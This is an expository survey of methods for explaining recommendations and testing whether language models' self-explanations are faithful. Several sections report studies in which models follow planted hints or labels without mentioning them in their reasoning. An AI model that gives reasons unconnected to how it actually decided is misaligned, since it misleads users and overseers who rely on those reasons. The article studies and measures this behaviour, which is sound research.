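LIME's formula is off by 0.75 on every score, but it puts the films in the right order for more viewers. Anyone explaining a ranking should therefore test whether the explanation gets the order right.

A high tau doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful, since a simple ranker could reproduce the order while using different evidence. Rudin raises the same objection to explanation models.

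### Measuring a change of place

Researchers who test explanations of recommendations usually treat each item in a user's history as an input. They remove the items that an explanation names, run the recommender again and see what happens to the recommended item. Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, use four measures of this kind:

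- POS@K is 1 if the item is still among the top K after the removal, and 0 if it is not. Low is good.
- DEL = score after the removal / original score. Low is good.
- INS = score with only the named inputs / original score. High is good.
- CDCG = 1 / log₂(1 + the item's place after the removal). Low is good.

DEL and INS are ratio versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so they depend only on the item's own score, while POS and CDCG depend on its place in the ranking. The table shows the removal measures for film A, again for the viewer with all four inputs at 1.

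| Input removed | Film A's score | Film B's score | DEL | CDCG | POS@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, space films | 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| x2, slow dramas | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |
| x3, late hour | 1 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0 |
| x4, session cut short | 1 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0 |

Removing x1 halves film A's score but leaves it first. Removing x3 drops it to second place, where CDCG is 1/log₂3, or 0.63. x3 is also the more important input under DEL, but only because of the weights in this formula. If the space-film term added 4 points to each film's score instead of 2, film A would score 6. DEL would then be 0.33 after removing x1 and 0.50 after removing x3, so x1 would count as more important even though it has no effect on the order.

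INS can mislead in the same way. With only x1 left, film B ranks first, with a score of 2.5 to film A's 2, yet INS is 0.5, which could be read as recovering half of the recommendation. With only x3 and x4 left, INS is 0.75 and film A ranks first, with a score of 3 to film B's 0.5.

### The smallest change that alters the recommendation

Some methods search directly for changes that would alter the ranking. *PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) defines an explanation as the smallest set of a user's own actions whose removal would put a different item on top. In its example, an online shop recommends a backpack to Alice. PRINCE's explanation is that she bought hiking shoes, reviewed a camera and rated a power bank, and that without these actions the shop would have recommended an iPad.

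The recommender behind PRINCE uses a network that links users, items, reviews and categories. An imaginary surfer starts at the user, follows links at random and keeps jumping back to the user. An item's score is the share of time that the surfer spends on it. To find the smallest set, PRINCE goes through these steps:

1. Choose a rival item.
2. For each of the user's actions, calculate how much it contributes to the recommended item's lead over the rival.
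3. Remove the action with the largest contribution, then the next largest, until the lead is gone.
4. Repeat for every rival, and report the smallest set found.

A toy network in the paper has a user with two actions. The recommended item scores 0.160 and its rival 0.085. One action contributes 0.095 to the recommended item's lead and the other contributes −0.022. Removing the first action makes the total contribution negative, and the rival overtakes the recommended item as predicted, by 0.110 to 0.078.

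Step 2 uses contributions to the lead because an action that helps both items can't explain why one is ahead. For film A, a search that removed inputs in order of their Shapley values for the film's score would start with x1, which leaves the ranking unchanged, then remove x3 as well and report both as reasons. Sorting by contribution to the lead instead shows that removing x3 alone changes the ranking. Removing x4 alone would also change it, but PRINCE would report only one of the two. Ghazimatin and colleagues accept that there may be several smallest sets.

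The PRINCE paper proves that its procedure finds a smallest set of the user's actions without trying every combination. In a study with paid online workers, people found PRINCE's explanations more useful than ones that described a path through the network. Such paths can reveal what other people bought, while PRINCE cites only the user's own actions. But the proof depends on how this recommender computes its scores, so PRINCE doesn't carry over to a neural network.

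ACCENT (Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy, 2021) extends the idea to neural recommenders. It uses influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how its output would change if one training example were removed. An earlier method, FIA, had applied them to the score of a single item. ACCENT instead estimates the effect on the score gap between the recommended item and a rival, and adds user actions to the explanation until the estimated gap closes.

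CountER, which Tan and colleagues introduced in the same year, changes the item rather than the user's history. It searches for the smallest reduction, in as few of the item's qualities as possible, that would push the item out of the top K. For example, it might find that a phone would not have made the list if its battery were slightly worse. A shopper can't act on this explanation as Alice could by deleting a review, but it shows which quality put the phone on the list.

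### From long lists to short explanations

LXR (2024) trains a second neural network to produce explanations. The network learns to pick the parts of a user's history that do well on removal tests. It is fast once trained, but each recommender needs its own training run.

LXR's original tests removed a fixed percentage of each user's history, which could mean 2 films for a viewer who has watched 20 and 50 for one who has watched 500. Services don't list 50 reasons under a title. The tests also mixed inputs that supported the recommendation with inputs that counted against it. For film A, this would be like testing slow dramas and the late hour as the same kind of reason. In 2025, Baklanov and colleagues revised the measures to separate the two kinds of input and remove the same small number of items for every user.

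Barkan and colleagues used both versions to test their own method, SPINRec, which builds on integrated gradients. It works as follows:

1. Write the user's history as a long list with a 1 for every item they have interacted with and a 0 for every other item.
2. Draw about ten histories of other users at random, to serve as baselines.
3. For each baseline, move in a straight line from that history to the user's own, and add up the gradients of the recommended item's score along the way. This gives one attribution per baseline.
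4. Run a removal test on each attribution and keep the one that does best.

Using real histories as baselines means that items the user has not chosen can also get credit. Suppose a recommender favours a family film partly because the viewer has never watched horror. If the baseline is a blank history, the entries for horror films stay at 0 along the line, so they get no credit. If the baseline user has watched horror films, the entries for those films change from 1 to 0 and can get credit. But the removal tests can't check that credit, because they only remove items that are in the user's history.

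The table gives POS@5 (lower is better) on MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, averaged over gradual removal of the user's history. The three recommenders are matrix factorisation, a variational autoencoder (a network that compresses a history and reconstructs it) and neural collaborative filtering, which combines factors with a neural network.

| Method | Matrix factorisation | Autoencoder | Neural collaborative filtering |
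|---|---|---|---|
| SPINRec | 0.410 | 0.189 | 0.185 |
| Path integration without sampling | 0.418 | 0.236 | 0.211 |
| FIA | 0.432 | 0.234 | 0.215 |
| LXR | 0.457 | 0.348 | 0.249 |
| LIME | 0.644 | 0.502 | 0.291 |
| Most similar items | 0.646 | 0.412 | 0.263 |
| ACCENT | 0.707 | 0.483 | 0.306 |
| SHAP | 0.812 | 0.602 | 0.501 |

SPINRec did best throughout this table and came first or tied for first in nearly all the other comparisons. SHAP did poorly, but the version tested groups the data into ten clusters, so its result is weak evidence about Shapley values in general. ACCENT's poor result is more surprising, since the method targets the order directly. It may have done poorly because it looks for a set just large enough to let one rival overtake, whereas this test needs a ranking of the whole history and counts success only when the item leaves the top five. Naming the most similar items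 beat LIME for two of the three recommenders. This gives some support to the familiar "similar items" explanation, though the table has no random ranking for comparison.

"Because you watched these two films" is rarely a complete reason for a recommendation, even when it comes from the best method available. When Barkan and colleagues removed the two films that SPINRec ranked highest, the recommended film stayed in the top five for 97.5% of users with matrix factorisation, 90.3% with the autoencoder and 86.4% with neural collaborative filtering. With four films removed, the figures were 91.1%, 68.7% and 63.7%. A long history usually contains many items that support the same recommendation, so removing a few makes little difference.

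With the autoencoder, keeping only SPINRec's top two films raised the recommended film's score to 3.6 times the original, so INS can't be measuring how much of the original score the explanation recovers. A history cut down to two films may also be unlike most of those the recommender was trained on.

### Choosing an explanation with the test that grades it

SPINRec's last step selects an attribution by a removal measure, and Barkan and colleagues then evaluate SPINRec with measures of the same kind. The scores still aren't self-assigned, because they depend on how the recommender behaves, and an explanation selected for passing such a test does pass it.

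The comparison with other methods is less fair. SPINRec gets about ten tries per recommendation and keeps the best, while LIME and FIA get one. On the autoencoder, path integration without the sampling did no better than FIA (0.236 against 0.234), so SPINRec's lead there comes from the sampling, from the choice among the samples, or from both. This test can't separate the two, because removing the sampling also removes the choice. Barkan and colleagues also found that INS improved as they sampled more baselines, up to about ten, which suggests that having more tries accounts for part of the gain.

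A fairer test would also run LIME ten times with different random samples and keep its best result, or grade every method by a measure that none had used for selection. LXR has a similar advantage to SPINRec because it trains on measures like those used for grading. It also matters that largely the same researchers developed LXR, the revised measures and SPINRec. SPINRec's attributions still describe the recommended item's score. Only the final selection can account for the item's place in the list, and only if the measure used for selection does.

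### Reviews as explanations

Some recommenders explain their recommendations with imitation customer reviews. They learn from past reviews to predict both how a user would rate an item and what the user would write about it. Researchers usually grade the predicted text by how closely it resembles the review the user actually wrote.

*On Faithfulness and Coherence of Language Explanations for Recommendation Systems* (Xie, McAuley and Majumder, 2022) shows how little this resemblance proves. Suppose a guest writes that they love a hotel for its great service, and the system writes that they love it for its great cookies. Measures of word overlap score the system's text highly because only one word differs, even though the reason is completely different. Measures that compare meaning can also fail. Sani and colleagues describe a garbled sentence that swapped "spacious" and "beautiful" between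 the rooms and the view but still scored 0.94 out of 1 on BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's representations of their words.

Even a perfect match between the explanation and the guest's review would not be evidence that the explanation is faithful. The review records the guest's opinion after the stay, but the recommender made its prediction before the stay, perhaps because people with similar histories had booked the same hotel.

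Xie and colleagues tested four such systems on reviews of films, hotels and restaurants. They couldn't observe the true reasons for a prediction, so they looked for signs that the text was unconnected to the prediction. In one test, they had a language model rewrite four- and five-star reviews as negative, and checked which version the system assigned a higher probability. This should be the original if the system's text reflects its ratings, and would be the original 50% of the time if the system doesn't distinguish between the two.

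Seven of the 12 results were within ten points of 50%. The highest was 70%, for a system called PEPLER on films, but on restaurant reviews PEPLER preferred the original only 21% of the time. PEPLER also predicted ratings less accurately than the other systems. Xie and colleagues warn that a strong language model can seem to explain something when it doesn't.

In a second test, each system had to pick out the real review from among 100 others that researchers had edited to mention the same aspect of the item. All four did better than chance, but poorly. In a third test, the tone of the generated text generally matched the predicted rating. That result needs checking, because the paper reports identical error figures for three quite different systems.

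These tests can show that an explanation is unfaithful, but passing them doesn't prove it is faithful. In *The Problem of Coherence in Natural Language Explanations of Recommendations*, Raczyński, Lango and Stefanowski (2023) call agreement between the text and the predicted rating a necessary condition for a useful explanation, and they built a system that improves it. But a system could match the tone of every rating and still make up all the reasons. For example, text praising the cookies would agree with a five-star prediction even if the prediction was based on the service.

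### True of the item, true of the recommender

An explanation of a recommendation can be wrong about the item or about the recommender. Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025), in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*, call these failures of factuality and of faithfulness, and illustrate both with *The Bourne Identity*. In one example, a system recommends the film because people who liked James Bond films also liked it. An explanation that cites its spy hero is true of the film but unfaithful, because the system did not use the plot. In the other, a system compares the content of films, and its explanation recommends *The Bourne Identity* to a fan of *Casino Royale* "because it is also in Paris". That is the kind of reason the system uses, but it is factually wrong.

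Papers in this literature use "fidelity" in different senses. Barkan and colleagues use it for agreement with the recommender, while Son and Bolton (2025), in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality*, use it for accurate information about the recommended item. A high fidelity score in one paper may therefore be unrelated to fidelity in the other.

Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, measured factuality for six systems on five categories of Amazon products. A language model broke each customer's review into single statements. One sweater review, for example, yielded a cute design, material that feels cheap and a size that runs true. The researchers then calculated two averages:

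- precision: the share of statements in the generated explanation that the customer's review supports
- recall: the share of statements in the customer's review that the generated explanation covers

The six systems had high BERTScores, from 0.81 to 0.90, but precision ranged from only 4% to 33%, and recall from under 1% to 30%. The generated texts sounded like the right kind of review but mostly made different points. This gap between BERTScore and the other two measures is a more lasting result than the exact percentages, which may not carry over to current models because the newest system, XRec, used a version of Llama 2, a language model from 2023.

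If the explanation mentions soft fabric and the customer wrote only about the design and the size, the statement counts as unsupported even if the fabric is soft. Low precision therefore doesn't mean that two thirds or more of the statements were false. The test measures how well a system predicts what one customer will say. It contains no information about what made the recommender choose the product, so even a score of 100% wouldn't show whether the explanation was faithful.

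*Rank, Don't Generate* (Kabongo, Satouf and Guigue, 2026) proposes that systems stop writing explanations and instead choose from statements that reviewers have already made. This prevents a language model from inventing features of an item, though the system can still repeat a reviewer's mistake. When the candidates were statements about the item in question, a simple method based on what the user's past reviews mention most matched or beat the best trained model. The benchmark therefore doesn't test faithfulness, because that method never consults a recommender and uses no information about why the item was recommended.

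### Language models as judges

Hiring people to rate explanations is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models instead. In a study by Wardatzky and colleagues, people preferred explanations with invented preferences to ones written only from the recommender's actual path. The study also gave the same task to 14 language models. Of the five kinds of explanation that both groups rated, the models also rated the path-only version lowest, with an average of 2.61 out of 5. They gave 3.55 to explanations whose writer knew nothing about the user or the recommender, and 3.58 to those written from the user's viewing history alone.

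The language models could have questioned some of the invented histories more easily than the people could, because their prompt listed three films that the user had watched. But like the people, they gave higher ratings to longer texts, which put the path-only explanations at a disadvantage.

The explanation also affected their opinion of the film. When asked whether the recommendation was of high quality and suited the user's taste, DeepSeek gave average ratings from 1.33 to 3.11 depending on the kind of explanation, although the films and viewing histories were the same. Wardatzky and colleagues advise checking the facts in explanations separately, because neither people nor language models reliably notice factual errors. The check would be easy for this recommender because it records the path from the user to each film.

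### Writing only about measured influences

FIRE, Sani and colleagues' system, lets a language model write only about influences that SHAP has measured. The language model first extracts users' needs and items' features from old reviews, such as a wish for variety in food or a hotel's closeness to town. The system groups similar phrases, counts how often each group appears in a user's or an item's reviews, and records the accompanying ratings. A set of decision trees uses these numbers to predict whether the user's opinion of the item will be positive, neutral or negative. The language model then writes a sentence of 20 to 30 words based on up to five of the most influential groups.

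The recommender's inputs therefore have names from the start, with little loss of accuracy. On a scale where 1 is perfect, FIRE scored 0.73 for hotels, 0.72 for films and 0.65 for restaurants, while the best of the review-based systems scored 0.74, 0.72 and 0.63.

FIRE's explanations also had the right tone and were more varied than those of most other systems. They usually matched the needs and features in the user's real review more often, though a system that retrieves old reviews did better on restaurant features (0.29 against 0.26). The tone result is unsurprising, because the prompt tells the language model which opinion the recommender predicted. Sani and colleagues themselves reject matching the review as a measure of faithfulness, and they report no test that removes the groups named in an explanation to see whether the prediction changes.

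Their procedure also doesn't appear to tell the language model the direction of each effect. It selects the groups with the largest absolute SHAP values, and they don't list the sign as part of the prompt. If noise complaints lowered a hotel's predicted rating but the overall prediction was positive, the language model would receive something like "noise levels" and an instruction to write a positive explanation, and it might well praise the quiet rooms. Language models made this kind of mistake with credit applications even when the prompt included the signs.

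Zhan (2026), in *CALMRec*, describes a stricter design. A language model turns the content of items and the user's reactions into short pieces of evidence, such as "compact camera", each with a record of where it came from. A separate program ranks the items. For every piece of evidence e, it then calculates the effect of deleting it on the recommended item's score:

Δ(e) = score with all the evidence − score without e

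The explanation may use only evidence with a Δ above a set threshold, and it must cite each piece it uses. If deleting the cited evidence doesn't lower the score, the system rejects the text and shows a general description of the item instead. The method handles direction properly because evidence that counted against the item has a negative Δ and is excluded. Like other tests that remove one input at a time, it could reject good reasons when either of two pieces of evidence would be enough on its own.

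The evidence for the design is thin so far. Zhan reports that deleting the cited evidence lowered the score by 0.18 on average at four checkpoints. But the system only cites evidence whose deletion lowers the score, so a drop is nearly guaranteed. Zhan does not compare it with the effect of deleting other evidence. Nearly all the other experiments concern recommendation quality.

CALMRec's filter also uses each reason's effect on an item's score rather than on its margin over another item. For film A, with a threshold of 0, it would rightly block "You like slow dramas" (Δ = −1) and "It is popular" (Δ = 0). But it would let through "You watch space films" (Δ = 2), which did nothing to put film A above film B. Calculating the effect of each deletion on film A's lead over film B would fix this. Space films would then get 0, slow dramas −1, and the late hour and the cut-short session 3 each,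 so only the reasons that decided the order would pass.

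## Reasons that language models give for their own decisions

In CALMRec, a separate program ranks the items, and a language model only describes the evidence. Many systems now use one language model for both tasks. It chooses a film, financial adviser or risk rating and then gives its reasons, which researchers call a self-explanation. A self-explanation is very easy to produce, and it seems authoritative because it comes from the same model that made the decision.

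### Why a self-explanation is another output

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. Suppose a streaming service gives such a model a viewer's history and asks it to choose between film A and film B. The model writes "film A". If the service then asks why, the model runs again on a longer text, which now contains the history, the choice and the question, and writes a likely continuation. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, treat the two steps as separate functions:

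- decision: Y = f(X, U_Y)
- explanation: Z = g(X, Y, U_Z)

X is the prompt, and each U stands for everything else that affects the result, such as tendencies learned in training. The second formula does not require Z to describe f. A model that chose film A because it came first in the list could write "You watch space films", because explanations of film choices usually look like that.

A model's explanation can still be accurate. The same network makes the decision and explains it, and while writing the explanation it could draw on internal states computed from the same prompt. But ordinary training rewards text that resembles human explanations or that people rate highly, and a model can produce such text without describing itself accurately. Claude did this when it added 36 and 59 by one method and described another.

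Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The answer can then depend on that text, whereas it cannot depend on an explanation written afterwards. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish causal faithfulness, meaning that the answer depends on the written reasoning, from explanatory faithfulness, meaning that the text reflects how the model decided. Reasoning can have the first property without the second. For example, if a hint in the prompt steers a model toward an answer, the model might write an argument that leads to that answer without mentioning the hint.

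### Changing one thing in the prompt

Atanasova and colleagues introduced the basic test of explanatory faithfulness in 2023, and it needs no access to the model's internals:

1. Ask the model a question and record its decision.
2. Insert a word or phrase into the question and ask again in a fresh conversation.
3. See whether the decision changed.
4. See whether the new explanation mentions the insertion.

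Cheah and colleagues illustrate it with Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model chooses "to be helpful" over "to take credit". The experimenter changes the sentence to "Jordan secretly stayed late" and asks again. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Explanation mentions "secretly" | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision changes to "to take credit" | The model discloses a real influence | The model hides a real influence |
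| Decision stays the same | The model cites a word that didn't change its decision | The model rightly leaves the word out |

The bottom left outcome is not always a fault. The word may have lowered the model's confidence without changing the decision, or it may have supported an answer that other words already supported.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) reports an unfaithful explanation from the language model Qwen2.5-72B. The model read about an older man sweeping the ground while another person entered a building, and had to judge whether it followed that the man was outdoors. It gave "can't tell" a probability of 99.8%. After the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it gave "yes, it follows" a probability of 93.8%. Its new explanation was that the man was sweeping the ground, which implies that he is outdoors, but he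 was also sweeping the ground in the original version. The explanation did not mention "greyish", and only rerunning the model with the word added revealed its effect.

The test checks only whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. An explanation that mentions "secretly" may still give other reasons that had no effect, so passing the test is much weaker evidence of faithfulness than failing it is of unfaithfulness.

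### Passing by mentioning everything

Atanasova and colleagues considered only the edits that changed the model's decision and measured how many of them the explanation mentioned. Siegel and colleagues point out that a model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question as its explanation, because the repeated question always contains the inserted word. Such an explanation gives no information about which words mattered.

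The remedy is to check whether explanations mention influential edits more often than harmless ones. Call the counts in the table of outcomes a and b for the top row and c and d for the bottom row. The phi coefficient, an ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, is

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)].

Here are three made-up models, each tested with 100 edits of which 20 changed the decision:

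| Model | Influential edits mentioned | Harmless edits mentioned | Score on the original test | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 100% | 0 |
| Repeats most of it | 18 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 90% | 0 |
| Is selective | 15 of 20 | 10 of 80 | 75% | 0.58 |

The selective model comes last on the original test and is the only one whose explanations carry any information. (For the model that repeats everything, φ is strictly undefined, and researchers count it as 0.)

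The 2024 version of the test also weighs each edit by the size of its effect. A yes-or-no test counts a shift from 49% to 51% as a changed decision and ignores a shift from 1% to 49%. Siegel and colleagues instead measure the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before and after the edit:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, where the sum runs over the possible answers.

For "greyish", the probability of "yes" rose by 93.6 points and the probability of "can't tell" fell by 93.7, so the distance is about 0.94, where the maximum is 1. The final score is the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word.

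The two tests can rank the same explanations very differently. The table shows results for Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, which gave its explanation after its answer.

| Task | Influential edits left unmentioned (low is good) | Correlation (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging pairs of sentences | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Spotting the sentence that defies common sense | 70.0% | 0.172 |

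Multiple-choice questions gave the best result on the original test but the worst correlation. Explanations for this task repeated much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words had affected the answer. Writing the explanation before the answer helped on the common-sense sentences (0.238) but not on the other two tasks.

In the 2025 paper on 75 models, Siegel and colleagues found that weighting by size adds little. Plain φ accounted for 92% of the variation in the weighted score, while the original test accounted for 9%. This is convenient because φ needs only the model's text, and many companies don't release probabilities. Siegel and colleagues also prove that explanations can't score well on either correlation if their mentions are unrelated to the effects of the edits.

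Correlations are also flawed, because they depend on how rare influential edits are. If only 1 edit in 100 changed the decision, the selective model would score 0.18 instead of 0.58, even if it mentioned influential and harmless edits at the same rates as before. The 2025 paper therefore proposes another measure. Researchers ask the model for explanations at several levels of detail, plot the share of influential edits mentioned against the share of harmless edits mentioned, and take the area under the curve. Chance gives a score of 0.5, while the selective model scores 0.81 however rare influential edits are. On all these measures, larger and more capable models gave more faithful explanations, up to the largest model tested, which had 72 billion parameters.

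All versions detect mentions by matching words, so they miss synonyms. They would also count "the word 'secretly' made no difference to my answer" as disclosing the word's influence, although it means the opposite.

### Hints that models follow without mentioning

A random adjective rarely changes a model's decision. Hints change decisions more often, and people have clear expectations about whether an honest explanation should mention a hint.

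*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Turpin and colleagues, made this a research topic. The researchers biased the prompts, for example by rearranging the worked examples so that the right answer was always option A, or by adding a user's suggested answer. Such biases lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote step-by-step reasoning for the wrong answers, and only one of the 426 such explanations that the researchers read mentioned the bias.

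Those models had no special training in reasoning, so Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models that did in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They planted hints, such as an answer attributed to a professor or hidden in the question's metadata, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both rates are far higher than one in 426, though the hints and scoring differ too much for a direct comparison. Both studies score only cues that changed the answer, so a model that mentioned every cue, influential or not, would pass. This would make a high rate less trustworthy, but it can't explain the low rates in these studies.

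Work from 2026 still finds large omissions in models' explanations. Cheah and colleagues tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, and found that before any special training they seldom disclosed the influence of phrases like "My teacher believes the answer is A". *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of altered cases to study hiring, loan approval and university admissions. According to Siegel and colleagues, it found that eight leading models had biases their explanations didn't mention. Some involved familiar factors such as gender, race and religion, and others involved less expected ones such as an applicant's Spanish fluency or the formality of their writing. A refused applicant could not learn of these biases from the explanation.

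### Advisers for clients and ratings for prompts

Hint studies check one planted factor. *Necessary or Sufficient?* asks the broader question of whether the reasons a model cites are the ones that mattered most among all those available. Pawar and colleagues gave models two tasks:

- **Recommending an adviser.** The model reads a made-up client profile with 18 fields, such as age, financial goals and investible assets, and picks one of 13 financial advisers.
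- **Rating a prompt.** The model reads an ordinary request with three or four risky passages added, and rates the risk from 1 to 5. The passages come from eight categories, such as jailbreak attempts (tricks to get round a model's safety rules), profanity and requests for illegal advice.

There were 100 cases of each. With each decision, the model had to choose the three most influential factors from a fixed list and rank them. The prompt told it to consider whether the outcome would change if the factor were different, and whether the factor alone would settle the outcome. Pawar and colleagues then measured each factor's necessity by replacing a client's detail with a very different one or deleting a risky passage, and its sufficiency by masking or removing the other factors.

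The table gives the average rank correlation between the model's order for the three factors it cites and their measured order. With three factors, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

| Model | Adviser: necessity | Adviser: sufficiency | Risk: necessity | Risk: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.181 | 0.169 | 0.479 | 0.603 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.571 | 0.273 | 0.573 | 0.698 |
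| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.153 | 0.265 | 0.014 | 0.354 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.194 | 0.288 | 0.414 | 0.524 |
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning | 0.428 | 0.515 | 0.429 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 0.452 | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.353 | 0.498 | 0.356 | 0.480 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.462 | 0.373 | 0.711 | 0.755 |
| Average | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.431 | 0.580 |

The paper counts these as eight models, but GPT-5.4 accounts for four of them. Counting it once lowers the average for adviser sufficiency to about 0.30 and hardly affects the others. Every correlation is positive, so the stated order carries information, but on average the adviser explanations did worse than a correct order with two neighbouring items swapped.

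Models also left out factors that mattered more than some of those they cited. In 57.6% of the adviser cases, at least one uncited factor had a higher necessity score than the weakest cited one, and the corresponding figure for sufficiency was 58.1%. The figures for the risk ratings were lower, at 25.8% and 8.9%, partly because those prompts have only three or four risky passages, so few can go uncited, whereas a client profile leaves 15 fields uncited. Chance also contributes, because each score rests on three trials and the highest of 15 rough scores will tend to be high partly by luck.

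Pawar and colleagues then compared the three cited factors, as a set, with the three strongest uncited ones. In the adviser task, average necessity was 0.584 for the cited set and 0.561 for the uncited set, and average sufficiency was 0.264 and 0.261. The uncited set had an advantage in this comparison, because its factors were the best three of 15, picked with hindsight. The cited factors would presumably do much better against three typical uncited ones. Many fields seem to have mattered about equally, and the models seem to have named some of the important ones without reliably finding the top three. An operator would often find the list useful as a place to start looking, but would be mistaken to treat it as complete.

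GPT-5.4 chose better factors to cite when it reasoned more. Judged by sufficiency, the share of adviser cases with a stronger factor that it didn't cite fell from 76% with no reasoning to 60%, 48% and 40% at the low, medium and high reasoning settings. For the risk ratings, the share fell from 25% to 12%, 9% and 3%. The order of the cited factors didn't improve as steadily. In the adviser cases, judged by necessity, the order was better at the medium setting than at the high one.

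It is less clear that the models' explanations drew on information about their own decision processes. Across all the clients, how often a field was cited correlated at 0.903 with its average necessity. But anyone who knows financial advice would guess that goals, age and assets matter, and different models cited similar fields and mostly put the shared ones in the same order. Pawar and colleagues don't report how well an outsider, such as a second language model that never saw the decision process, could have predicted the important factors. Without that comparison, the correlation could reflect either self-knowledge or general knowledge of financial advice.

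General knowledge may also explain one of the errors. When jailbreak attempts were present, models cited them more often than any other category as a reason for their risk ratings, perhaps because "jailbreak" sounds the most serious. Harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more influence on the ratings.

Necessity is a rough measure in the risk task because a one-point change in the rating counts as a different decision. For Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, replacing the top-cited passage with another from the same category changed the rating in 31% of trials. Some of the measured influence of a category may therefore come from the passage's exact wording.

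### Claims about a procedure

Some self-explanations describe a method, which a reader can compare with the result. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile of Maastricht University did this for group recommendations in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (2025). They made up 1,500 groups of four people, each of whom had rated 25, 50 or 75 items from 0 to 100. Each of four small language models picked ten items for each group and explained how it chose them.

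Several standard methods combine ratings, and they can favour different items. If one item has ratings of 90, 20, 20 and 20 and another has 60 from everyone, adding up the ratings favours the second, by 240 to 150, while going by the highest single rating favours the first. The table shows the results for 75 items. A match of 1 means that the model's list is as good as the one the method would give. Random lists scored about 0.4.

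| Model | Match with summed ratings | Match with highest single rating | Claims averaging | Claims similarity | Claims diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 74% | 75% | 6% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 78% | 1% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.72 | 79% | 1% | 26% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 94% | 1% | 46% |

Averaging and adding give the same order here because everyone rated every item. A model that averaged would match the ranking by summed ratings perfectly, and none did. Gemma's explanations described averaging in 74% of cases with 25 items, but its lists were closer to the ranking by highest single rating (0.95) than to the ranking by sum (0.91).

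Waterschoot and colleagues suggest that the models may have balanced average ratings against similarity and diversity, as described in the models' explanations, and that this partly explains why the match got worse with more items. A simpler possibility is that the models made more mistakes with 300 numbers than with 100. The items had names like "Item 12" and no descriptions, so a model could only have judged their diversity from the ratings. One test would be to change the ratings so that two items on Mistral's list have nearly identical patterns. If Mistral takes diversity into account, it should then drop one of them.

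### Judges that follow a label

Language models also explain their verdicts when they grade other systems' work. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as judges of summaries. In the main experiments, the same language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, and only the labels changed. A judge might see one summary labelled as a language model's and the other as an older program's, then see the labels swapped. It might also see a summary with an impressive but meaningless badge.

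Tapwal and colleagues had judges give a verdict on texts with swapped labels, then revealed the true labels. The judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases. The texts had not changed, so the new explanations could not be based on new evidence from them. Some of the changes may have happened because the judges were asked again, since the experiment had no condition in which a judge saw the same labels twice.

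Swapping a label could change the stated reasons even when it did not change the verdict. In these cases, Mistral's explanations used language that fitted the label about 43% of the time and Llama's 25% to 35%, while the other three models stayed at 10% or below. The paper also reports that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under its formula, a value above 0.5 means that the vectors representing the meanings of two explanations point in opposing directions. That would be strange for two comments on the same pair of summaries, so these values are best set aside until someone reproduces them.

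Judges who had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts after the reveal. A stricter procedure reduced this to between 5% and 22%. The judge first wrote notes with quotations from the texts, could not edit them afterwards, and scored the summaries from the notes alone. When they saw no labels, judges who followed this procedure also declared ties for 82% to 94% of the near-equivalent pairs, compared with 71% to 84% for judges who only had to consider the four criteria and almost none for judges who gave a verdict straight away. A tie is the right verdict on two paraphrases, so the stricter procedure improved the judging as well as the explanations.

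### Models that report their own weights

The strongest evidence that models can describe their decisions comes from an experiment that ruled out guessing from general knowledge. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options such as flats or holidays according to randomly generated weights for their features. For example, ceiling height might have a large weight and natural light a small negative one. The training examples showed only the choices, not the weights. When asked how much each feature counted, the models reported weights that correlated with the ones that governed the choices.

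The models could not have guessed those answers from common sense, because the weights were arbitrary. Further training on accurate reports improved their answers, including those about decisions that the researchers hadn't trained. The models may have worked out the weights by considering what they would choose in various cases, instead of reading them off an internal state. Either method would help someone who wants to know why the model prefers one flat.

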